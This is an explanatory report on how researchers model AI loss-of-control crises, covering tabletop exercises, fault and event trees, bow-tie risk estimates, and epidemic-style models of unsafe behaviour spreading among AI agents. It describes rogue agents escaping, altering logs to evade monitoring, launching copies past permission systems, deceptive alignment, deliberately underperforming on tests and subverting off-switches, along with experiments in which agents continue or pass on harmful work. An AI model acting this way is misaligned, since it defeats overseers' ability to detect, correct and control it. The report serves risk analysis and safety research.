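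Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. It relies on the recollections of three facilitators who also helped to design the game and write the paper. The facilitators had exchanged lessons over the years, so their recollections were not independent. They had filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to do so.

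The rules also produced some of the patterns. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the limit of two policy actions a turn must have made it harder for governments to keep up. Slow governments in the game are therefore only weak evidence that real ones would be slow. The facilitators' observations about broken agreements are somewhat more informative, because players were free to keep their promises.

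### Rehearsals inside companies

In October 2026, Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic declined to comment, while an OpenAI spokesperson said teams at the company discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare.

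The Axios article, which appears in full as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), is mostly about politics. The planners expect a public backlash, and they mainly want to educate members of Congress before Congress responds to a disaster. They assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would find it hard, partly because the economy now depends heavily on investment in AI and partly because anyone can already download many capable models.

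These are reasonable things to plan for, and a hurried political response could affect how a crisis develops. But the article has no details of how a company's staff would find and stop a group of escaped agents, or how well they have done so in practice. Companies may rehearse this too without publishing the results.

Official exercises can be just as opaque. In June 2024, the US agency CISA held the first federal exercise to simulate an attack with AI companies, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency did not disclose what incident was simulated, which is standard practice. Secrecy may help people speak openly about their weaknesses, but it prevents outside researchers from using what happened to build or check a model.

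### Language models as substitute players

Exercises with officials take up busy people's time, so some researchers have used AI models as players instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at once. Payne adapted their options from the strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, and they ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

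Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, featured in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only one was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident built into Payne's simulation raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

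Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight and escalated much further when there was one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features.

The scoring may explain part of the result. A side that took more drastic action than its opponent gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won. A model that conceded would therefore usually have lost territory. Payne suggests other explanations, for example that training makes escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

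The study measured how three AI models behave when asked to lead a state in a crisis with another state, so it is poor evidence about how people would respond to a rogue AI. It had no human players for comparison, and Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis.

The opponent was also very different. A rival state has territory and a government that wants to survive, so threats and bargains can influence it. The agents in RAND's scenario had no known motives and did not communicate. Each side in Payne's games was also a single decision-maker, whereas many of the difficulties RAND's players identified came from coordinating with companies, foreign governments and the public.

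Payne argues that language models could play thousands of games, and that the results would be useful if researchers first established where models do and do not reason like people. More games would measure the models' behaviour more precisely but would not make the models more like officials. A better way to test how closely models resemble officials would be to give both the same Robot Insurgency briefing and compare their decisions.

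### Using exercises in an escalation model

Exercises are most useful for finding possibilities that a modeller has missed. For example, a modeller who had drawn step 4 of the chain as a single event, in which the response either works or fails, might use RAND's results to add separate branches for blaming China, terrorists or an AI agent. They might also add a delay before officials discover the truth, and a branch where frightened civilians destroy machines that the response depends on.

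The sessions cannot be used to estimate the probabilities of those branches. All four RAND groups wanted to cooperate with China in the second phase, but that does not make it nearly certain that a real government would. If only half of all possible groups favoured cooperation, all four would still favour it about 6% of the time. Having 50 players adds little evidence, because people in the same discussion influence one another.

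A larger problem is that the sessions are not a random sample of crises or of governments. RAND's designers wrote the crisis to emphasise loss of control. They also gave players courses of action to discuss, and changed both these and the scenario slightly between sessions. Most players had never held the kind of post they were playing, and none faced the consequences of a bad decision. Smith and colleagues sensibly report the issues and missing capabilities that came up, without treating the number of groups that mentioned each one as a forecast.

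RAND has also run larger exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The centre responsible for the series has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. More sessions reduce the chance that one unusual group will distort the results, but they do not remove the influence of the people who wrote the scenario.

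Exercises would be more informative if organisers changed one feature at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that future versions could let players attribute the attack quickly, or could assume that the country had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If groups with quick attribution consistently chose less aggressive responses than groups without it, modellers would have some evidence that faster attribution reduces the risk of a wider conflict. They would still not know how likely either response was in a real crisis.

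## How are probabilities put on a chain of events?

To estimate how likely a crisis is, a modeller needs a probability for each branch of a scenario and a rule for combining those probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual rules to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which calculated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe from the probabilities of many smaller failures.

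Regulators partly rejected that study in 1979, but it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about. The Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such minor events. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the research organisation SaferAI cites this history as a reason to try something similar for AI, even if the first estimates are poor.

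### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. The analyst supplies the causes, the gates and a probability for each basic cause, and can then calculate the probability of the top event and find its "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of causes that produce it.

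In step 2 of the five-step chain, a rogue deployment goes undetected. In this example, that happens if automated monitoring misses the deployment AND staff dismiss the extra load. Monitoring misses the deployment if nobody has extended it to the spare machines OR if the agents have altered the logs. With invented probabilities of 0.4 for the gap in coverage and 0.2 for altered logs, monitoring fails with probability 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52. If staff dismiss the load 60% of the time, step 2 has a probability of 0.52 × 0.6, or about 0.31.

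This tree has two minimal cut sets, and the staff's mistake is in both. Persuading staff to investigate every unexplained load would therefore block both routes, while better coverage would block only one.

In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew an early fault tree of how an artificial superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. They put no probabilities on it but saw it as a foundation for adding them, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

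An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. At each branch, the analyst supplies the probability of failure given everything that has happened so far. The tree then gives a probability for every possible ending. If the initiating event is a rogue deployment and each later step of the chain has a probability of 0.3, the endings are as follows.

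| Ending | Probability, given a rogue deployment |
|---|---|
| Staff detect the deployment early | 0.700 |
| It goes undetected but gains no further access | 0.210 |
| It gains access, but the response works | 0.063 |
| The response fails, but people later restore control | 0.019 |
| People cannot restore control | 0.008 |

A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree around one central event. Causes are on the left, with barriers meant to prevent the event, and consequences are on the right, with barriers meant to limit the damage. The analyst supplies a probability for each cause and a failure probability for each barrier, and uses the diagram to calculate the probability of the central event and of each consequence.

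Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram for the loss of effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes it lists include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Limits on computing power are one of the barriers meant to prevent the loss of control, and an internationally coordinated shutdown is one of those meant to limit the consequences if it happens. They do not quantify the diagram.

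### Multiplying along the chain

Suppose that step 1, the start of a rogue deployment at a given company in a given year, also has a probability of 0.3. If the five steps are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the others, the whole chain has a probability of 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or about 1 in 400. A modest increase in each estimate, from 0.3 to 0.5, makes the chain about 13 times as likely, with a probability of 0.031, or about 1 in 32.

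The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith broke the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, the first being that it will be feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically. His probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

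Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim assuming that the earlier claims were true. Multiplying these estimates is valid even if the claims are closely related, because the probability of A and B is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Using a claim's unconditional probability instead can give the wrong answer.

### How a shared cause changes the answer

Suppose now that some companies have a hidden weakness that affects every step. A company has it with probability 0.2. If it does, each step has a probability of 0.9, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of only 0.15. The average for each step is still 0.3, because (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.15) = 0.3. But the probability of the whole chain is now:

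(0.2 × 0.9⁵) + (0.8 × 0.15⁵) ≈ 0.118

That is about 49 times the answer for independent steps, even though the five steps have the same individual probabilities in both cases. The answer is higher because each step that happens is evidence that the company has the weakness, which makes the next step more likely.

| Step | Probability, given all earlier steps | Probability of the hidden weakness once this step has happened |
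|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.9995 |

The chance that a rogue deployment becomes a crisis changes even more, from 0.8% with independent steps to 39% with the hidden weakness.

The figure of 0.118 is an average across companies with and without the weakness. A company with the weakness has a 59% chance of going through the whole chain, and one without it has a chance below 0.01%. An inspector would therefore learn more by finding out whether a company has the weakness than by measuring the average for step 3 more precisely.

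Several conditions could link the steps, most obviously the AI system's own ability. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, and a model that can do both might also find passwords and survive a clean-up. A company might use copies of one model both to do the work and to monitor it, so the monitor would share the agents' blind spots. An overstretched security team could miss the deployment in the first week and then mishandle the response in the second. The three companies in the chain might all rely on the same login service.

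Dependence between events can also make a chain less likely. Agents that break into more systems give more people a chance to notice them, and an early alarm may put staff on guard. But modellers shouldn't count on this to offset the common causes, since a very capable system is also the most likely to avoid raising the alarm.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent such links explicitly. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow runs from an influence to what it affects. The analyst supplies the diagram and a table of each node's probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The network then calculates the probability of any node or combination of nodes, and updates these probabilities when someone enters new evidence.

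The hidden weakness would be one node with arrows to all five steps. If an investigator enters that step 1 has happened, the probability of the weakness rises from 20% to 60%, and the forecasts for the later steps rise with it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) see this reasoning from an effect back to its cause as one of the method's main attractions. They also point to engineers who have used Bayesian networks to model domino effects in industrial plants, where major accidents are rare and data is scarce.

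The drawback is the large number of inputs. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows. Even without full tables, Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper, five quantities have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models of AI risk assume independence, which they call "rarely justified". But some of the 22 experts at the workshop doubted that more complicated models were worthwhile when the data was so poor, because the extra detail might only make guesses look accurate.

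A reasonable compromise is to add one or two common causes that could affect every event in the chain, such as the model's ability, and leave out the weaker links. In the example above, one added node accounts for the entire 49-fold difference.

### The six-step method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed method for AI. Its main example is criminals and governments using AI for cyberattacks.

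1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, from which the researchers selected a small set.
2. Break each scenario into factors. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is broken down further into the stages of an attack.
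3. Estimate a baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Experts supply these numbers.
6. Combine the estimates in a Bayesian network to get a range for annual damage.

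In a made-up example, 20 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, which adds up to $10 million of damage a year.

The last step is to account for the experts' uncertainty. Murray and colleagues turn each expert's estimate of a probability into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 7 has a mean of 0.3 and puts 90% of the probability between about 0.10 and 0.55. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage in dollars, they use a related curve called a PERT distribution. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a and b are the lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one.

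A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. A computer draws one value at random from each curve, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the final figure is.

Dependence matters here too, because experts can be wrong about several steps for the same reason. Suppose each step of the five-step chain had the Beta distribution above. Drawing a separate value for each step in each run would give an average result of 0.0024, as before. If the computer instead drew one value per run and used it for all five steps, the average would be about 0.0105, more than four times as high. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the values in a run from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together.

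They also ask experts to estimate the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds, given that the previous stage did. This works if the experts understand that all the earlier stages must have succeeded too. In the hidden-weakness example, an expert who thought only about the previous stage would answer 0.6 for every stage after the first, and the probability of the whole chain would come to 0.039 instead of 0.118.

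The method also leaves out other links. It does not account for more people attempting an attack when it becomes more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues also warn that tests may underestimate what a model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly. That would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and they expect that the chance of this happening, if included, would affect the results more than any other input.

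### What the method has produced so far

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of them. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI models have improved a great deal since late 2025.

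The comparisons between stages may be more useful than the totals. In a ransomware attack on a small company, attackers without AI found it harder to gain higher privileges on a machine than to move between machines. The experts estimated that with AI, moving between machines became the harder part. A defender could use that result even if the estimate of total damage were badly wrong.

One reader of SaferAI's post questioned whether multiplying many small estimates is better than asking experts how much damage they expect. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses make defenders spend more, so a fixed chain may leave out the considerations that matter most. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that an explicit model shows where they disagree. It conceded that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, and said it hoped to try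 both approaches and compare them.

This objection seems even stronger for loss of control. Experts estimating each stage of a cyberattack can draw on a long history of attacks, but no loss-of-control crisis has been observed.

### Has anyone quantified loss of control?

Murray and colleagues think their method would also suit loss of control, but all its published applications are to cyber misuse. SaferAI had planned to extend it to loss of control, but in the discussion below the post, the team wrote that it was instead pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature".

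Step 3 of the method has no clear meaning for loss of control, because people cannot lose control of AI in a world without AI. There may also be no attackers to count. The nearest equivalent would probably be the number of AI agents in use and how often each one tries to do something outside its limits.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a way to quantify that early part. It treats an agent's work as a series of attempts, each of which leads to approved completion, a safe stop, an escape from the permitted scope, or another attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first three outcomes have probabilities of 5%, 4% and 1% at every attempt. An agent allowed one attempt escapes 1% of the time, one allowed five escapes about 4% of the time, and one allowed to continue indefinitely escapes 10% of the time.

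The share of agents that escaped in a test therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts the agents had. The analysis uses data from 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations, but it covers only the first step of a chain like the one above.

A bow-tie assessment published in June 2026 puts the probability of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, using central estimates for its inputs. It identifies six threats and assigns two or three preventive barriers to each. It then multiplies the probability of each threat by the failure probabilities of its barriers and adds up the six results.

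| Threat | Probability of the threat | Failure probabilities of its barriers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Permanent lock-in of the wrong values | 12% | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switches | 14% | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 2.2% |
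| Malicious misuse | 10% | 0.45, 0.55 | 2.5% |

The barriers against deceptive alignment, for example, are training a model to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that keep working as models improve. The six results add up to about 12.4%, so the simulation contributes very little beyond simple arithmetic, and the answer depends almost entirely on the inputs.

Many of those inputs have weak support. The analysts based the 60% failure rate for containment partly on role-playing experiments in which one person, playing an AI, tried to talk another into letting it out. They inferred the 18% for power-seeking from a survey in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. For several barriers, they acknowledge in their notes that the range they used does not appear in any source.

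They also report that the result agrees with expert estimates of AI risk. They derived many of the inputs from such estimates, so the agreement does not independently confirm the result.

The 90% interval, from 11.3% to 14.4%, is much too narrow. The simulation drew each input independently, so high values for some inputs tended to cancel out low values for others. But if the analysts were too optimistic about one barrier, they may well have been too optimistic about the rest. Setting every input to the bottom of its published range gives about 4%, and setting them all to the top gives about 30%. Even in the analysts' own sensitivity test, which moved only the six threat probabilities together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%.

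The assumption that barriers fail independently matters even more. If the other barriers against a threat always failed whenever the most reliable one did, the same inputs, added up in the same way, would give a total of about 38%, three times the published figure. That is an extreme assumption, but a system able to deceive its monitors might well defeat several barriers at once.

Adding the threats of power-seeking and off-switch subversion together may count some cases twice, because a power-seeking system would have good reason to subvert its off-switches. Misuse contributes about a fifth of the total, even though a criminal who directs an obedient AI system still controls it.

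On the right side of the bow-tie, the assessment gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale and presents this as the outcome if control is lost. But its stated formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the probability of losing control. The low score therefore mostly reflects the 87% chance that control is never lost, and is no reason to think that a loss of control would be mild. If the probability of losing control is left out, the central inputs give a total of about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds up six separate consequences.

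The assessment's assumptions are public, so readers can find these problems. They can reasonably treat the 12.8% as a summary of the analysts' assumptions and as very weak evidence about the actual risk.

### Why feedback needs a different model

None of the four diagrams can directly represent a loop. In Sourbut's account of escalation, weak monitoring lets agents gain access, and the agents then use that access to weaken monitoring further. A standard Bayesian network does not allow such a loop, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. It calculates the probability of each node from the nodes that point to it, so it needs an order in which causes come before effects, and a loop has no such order.

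The usual solution is to give each node a date. Monitoring on Monday affects access on Tuesday, which affects monitoring on Wednesday. All the arrows then point forwards in time, and the network can represent a failure as it grows. But five nodes over 30 days become 150, and the analyst has to estimate how strongly each day affects the next. The length of the interval also matters, since a model with daily steps would miss most of what happens if agents can act within minutes.

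Other models use equations to track how quantities change. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, presents one in which overseers who fall behind lose the AI assistance they need to catch up. Agent-based models simulate many individual agents and defenders that react to one another. They can easily represent feedback loops, but the modeller has to specify how each side would behave, including in situations nobody has observed.

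## How do models represent unsafe behaviour spreading among AI agents?

Spread models track how many agents are behaving unsafely, whereas event trees and bow-ties can record only that a failure has spread. The number matters because a security team that could remove five rogue agents might fail against five thousand. Spread models assume that an affected agent can affect others, either by starting new agents or by getting existing ones to adopt its behaviour. Modellers use them to calculate whether the number of affected agents will grow or shrink.

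Researchers have borrowed most of these models, and the idea of a reproduction number, from the study of disease. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) defines the basic reproduction number as the average number of new infections that one infectious person causes in a group where everyone is susceptible. For AI agents, it is the average number of other agents to which one affected agent spreads the unsafe behaviour. The spread can sustain itself if this number is above 1, but fades if it is below 1 unless something restarts it.

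### Branching processes

The simplest spread model is a branching process. Suppose every affected agent has two chances to start or convert another agent, and each chance succeeds independently with probability p. Each affected agent then leads to an average of m = 2p newly affected agents. If p is 0.4, m is 0.8, so 100 affected agents lead to about 80 in the next generation and 64 in the one after.

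Even when m is above 1, spread can fail through bad luck at the start. Let q be the probability that the line founded by one agent eventually dies out. Each of the agent's two chances comes to nothing if it fails, or if it succeeds but the new agent's own line later dies out. Both chances must come to nothing, so:

q = (1 − p + pq)²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ((1 − p)/p)², and the smaller one is the probability that the line dies out. That probability is 1 if p is 0.5 or less.

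| p | m | Probability that the line survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 89% |

These figures are for one founding agent. If ten agents escape together and p is 0.55, the chance that at least one line survives is about 98%, because all ten lines would have to die out separately.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, simulated this process for agents that ask a permission system to let them launch copies of themselves. A line of copies counted as escaped if it reached 100,000 agents. At p = 0.55, 32.9% of the simulated lines escaped, compared with the 33.1% given by the formula. The simulation involved no AI agents, so this agreement confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence of how real agents behave.

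The simulation is still useful for judging safeguards. If each agent makes eight requests, the threshold is an approval rate of 12.5%. Even a system that refused 86% of requests would approve enough for about a fifth of the lines to escape. A cap on the total number of launches worked better, because it stopped growth whatever the approval rate. But an operator can enforce these safeguards only on machines it controls, so neither would restrain agents already running elsewhere.

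The sharp threshold also makes forecasts near it sensitive to small errors in p. If a laboratory saw 52 successes in 100 attempts, the true value of p could easily be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.62, so the chance of survival could be anywhere from zero to more than 60%. Measuring p to within two percentage points would take about 2,400 attempts. Small errors matter much less far from the threshold. At p = 0.2, for example, the forecast would be extinction even if the estimate were off by 0.1 in either direction.

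### When new cases keep arriving

Affected agents can remain a permanent problem even if every line dies out. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows this for agents that keep escaping from an authorised system. Suppose each affected agent leads to an average of *m* = 0.9 affected agents in the next generation, and *a* new ones appear in each generation independently of those already there. Over all generations, each new arrival adds an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, including itself. The population therefore settles at an average of *a*/(1 − *m*), or 10*a*.

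With five arrivals per generation, there would be about 50 affected agents at any time. An investigator who saw 50 agents month after month might wrongly conclude that one group was sustaining itself. Removing all 50 would help only briefly, since there would be about 25 affected agents again within seven generations. Halving the arrivals or reducing m from 0.9 to 0.8 would permanently halve the population.

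A loss-of-control crisis could therefore occur even with a reproduction number below 1. If ordinary incident response cleared each group but never stopped new ones from appearing, the loss of control could persist indefinitely.

### An epidemic model of unsafe behaviour

In a branching process, the modeller supplies the value of p. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, explain what p might depend on. They work at Zhuque Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, and built their model in response to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. The model follows sessions, each of which is one agent's run on a task, through accidental deviation, contagion and recovery.

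An accidental deviation occurs when an agent doing legitimate work adopts an unsafe strategy that no other agent gave it. Accidental deviations could be rare yet almost inevitable in a large system. If each decision had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, 100,000 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

An unsafe plan spreads only if it can reach another session and that session then acts on it. A session recovers when it corrects itself or when someone isolates or resets it. A recovered session has no lasting immunity, so it can act on an unsafe plan again.

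If all agents are alike, the reproduction number is:

contacts per hour × hours until recovery × probability that a contact adopts the behaviour

In an invented example, an affected session passes material to two other sessions an hour, stays affected for three hours, and converts 20% of those it reaches, so the reproduction number is 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2. Detecting and resetting affected sessions an hour sooner would reduce it to 0.8. Preventing accidental deviations would reduce the number of outbreaks that start, as cutting arrivals does in Cadotte's calculation, but would not change the reproduction number.

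Real systems often mix several types of agent, and averaging across them can mislead. Suppose a coordinating agent that goes wrong affects four worker agents on average, while an affected worker affects only 0.2 coordinators. One coordinator then leads to four workers, who lead to only 0.8 coordinators, so the spread fades, even though the plain average of 4 and 0.2 is 2.1, which suggests rapid growth. To avoid this error, Wu and colleagues put the numbers for every pair of types in a table called a next-generation matrix. The reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, which measures long-run growth per step. Here it is √0.8, or about 0.89. If each worker affected 0.3 coordinators instead, it would be about 1.10 and the behaviour could spread.

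### Who is in contact with whom

The pattern of contacts matters as well as their number. *Epidemic reproduction numbers in spatial networks* (Ghadiri, Saramäki and Hiraoka, 2026) compares a modelled population that mixes evenly with one in which people mostly meet their neighbours. The same disease had a lower basic reproduction number in the second population, because infectious people shared contacts, which left each of them fewer people to infect. It warns that a reproduction number may not predict an epidemic's course if the network is unknown. Similarly, unsafe behaviour could spread very differently among agents that all read one shared file than among agents that hand work along a line, even if each contact were equally persuasive.

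It is also uncertain whether a single contact is enough to spread unsafe behaviour between agents. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) distinguishes simple contagion, which can spread through a single contact, from complex contagion, which requires several reinforcing contacts. Links between distant groups speed up simple contagion but may do little for complex contagion, since each link provides only one contact. The Tencent model is closer to simple contagion because each contact has an independent chance of spreading the behaviour.

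Some data on how behaviour spreads among AI agents comes from Moltbook, a social network for them. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identifies 10,323 cascades there, 97% of them memes or other text. Agents became more likely to adopt something as they saw it more often, but each additional exposure had less effect. This is a poor fit for both simple contagion, which would produce a straight line, and complex contagion, which would produce an accelerating curve. These observations come from a real platform, but agents may respond differently to a proposal to break into a server than to a meme.

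### The Tencent experiment

Wu and colleagues tested one part of their model, which is whether an agent continues unsafe work it receives from another agent. They built 20 scenarios in isolated simulators with made-up data, covering tasks such as customer refunds, software releases and medical records. Each scenario contained a specific prohibited action and a safe alternative.

Natural examples of unsafe work are hard to collect on demand, so the researchers generated them with a Qwen model modified to refuse less often. Each example stopped just before the prohibited action took effect. The researchers gave the example to the model under test as if it were that model's own earlier work and told it to continue. For comparison, they also gave the model a normal version of the task and, separately, asked it directly to do the harmful thing. A protected log recorded which prohibited actions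 the model carried out.

The main results cover four "routes", each a model served by a particular provider. The figures are percentages of 20 scenarios, each run once.

| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure to unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

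Harm occurred in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks after exposure. An agent that rarely starts unsafe behaviour may therefore readily continue it. A developer who tests only direct requests could miss this, because both GLM models resisted those requests fairly well.

The amount of unsafe work also made a difference. When the researchers supplied only part of the record to two of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in at most 20% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none. But DeepSeek never completed the task safely and mostly ran out of time or left it unresolved, so the absence of harm is not evidence that it recognised the problem and recovered.

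Wu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They did not measure a natural rate of first deviations, and 20 normal tasks were too few to reveal a rare one, since even with no harm in 20 runs the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13.9%. They also did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. The experiment ended with the agent that received the unsafe work, so it does not show whether that agent would have passed anything on. In a separate check of public test systems, they found that supposedly independent runs can sometimes exchange information over a connection that exists by default. But they gave one run the other's address and used no AI agents in this check, so they did not show that agents would find the connection themselves.

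The figures therefore do not give a reproduction number. If every agent that caused harm also spread the behaviour, each affected session would have to reach more than 2.5 others at 40% adoption, or just over one at 95% adoption, for the spread to sustain itself. Nobody has measured how many other sessions an affected session would reach.

### Does the behaviour travel more than one step?

Other laboratory experiments have measured individual steps, with mixed results. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a misaligned goal that it could not carry out in its current session, then tested whether a later agent with ordinary instructions would carry it out after reading what the first had left behind. The first agent passed the goal on and the later one acted on it in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, in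 18% when they described only its values, and in none when they were neutral.

The researchers induced the first agent's misalignment, so neither figure is a natural rate. They also measured only whether the later agent acted on the goal, not whether it recruited others. If it recruited others as readily as the first agent had, sustained spread would take two successors per agent at 58% and six at 18%.

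Das and colleagues also found signs of recovery. They followed ten goals through up to 100 unrelated sessions, and the three most harmful lost much or all of their effect. In one case, an intervening agent identified the stored goal as malicious and left a warning for later agents.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to persuade other agents. In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them began with instructions to spread an idea. The researchers had refined these instructions over many rounds to make them as contagious as possible. Harmful ideas still spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. A brief warning in their instructions made the agents almost immune. Papadopoulos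 and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

A harmless preference faded even faster along a chain of three agents in *Contagion Networks* (2026). In one run, the contagion coefficient measured 0.254 at the first step and 0.113 at the second; any value below 1 means the preference weakens. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated reproduction numbers with spread over several rounds in the laboratory. Spread continued after its original source was removed in three of six models, and the estimate was wrong for one model.

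The high rates at Tencent and in the work of Das and colleagues are for a single step of spread, so they do not conflict with the weak spread found elsewhere at later steps. A modeller who assumed that every step would be as easy as the first would probably overestimate the danger. However, the experiments that followed several steps mostly used small groups and older models, and they differ too much to yield a common figure.

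### How cooperation could create a population threshold

In the models so far, agents do not become better at spreading as their numbers grow. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) drop that assumption in *Ecology of AI Agents*, where agents break into computers to run more agents and can share the work and their discoveries.

In each period, a group of N agents makes one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the group is lost in every period whether or not the attempt succeeds. The average change per period is:

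N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

The group grows on average when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on group size, so either all groups would tend to grow or all would tend to shrink. If agents cooperate, larger groups are more likely to succeed, so small groups may shrink while large ones grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

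Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls by a fixed proportion whenever the group doubles:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures the gain from cooperation. In one illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, a group needs a 20% success rate to break even, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would find that the group could not sustain itself, although 500 agents of the same kind would tend to multiply.

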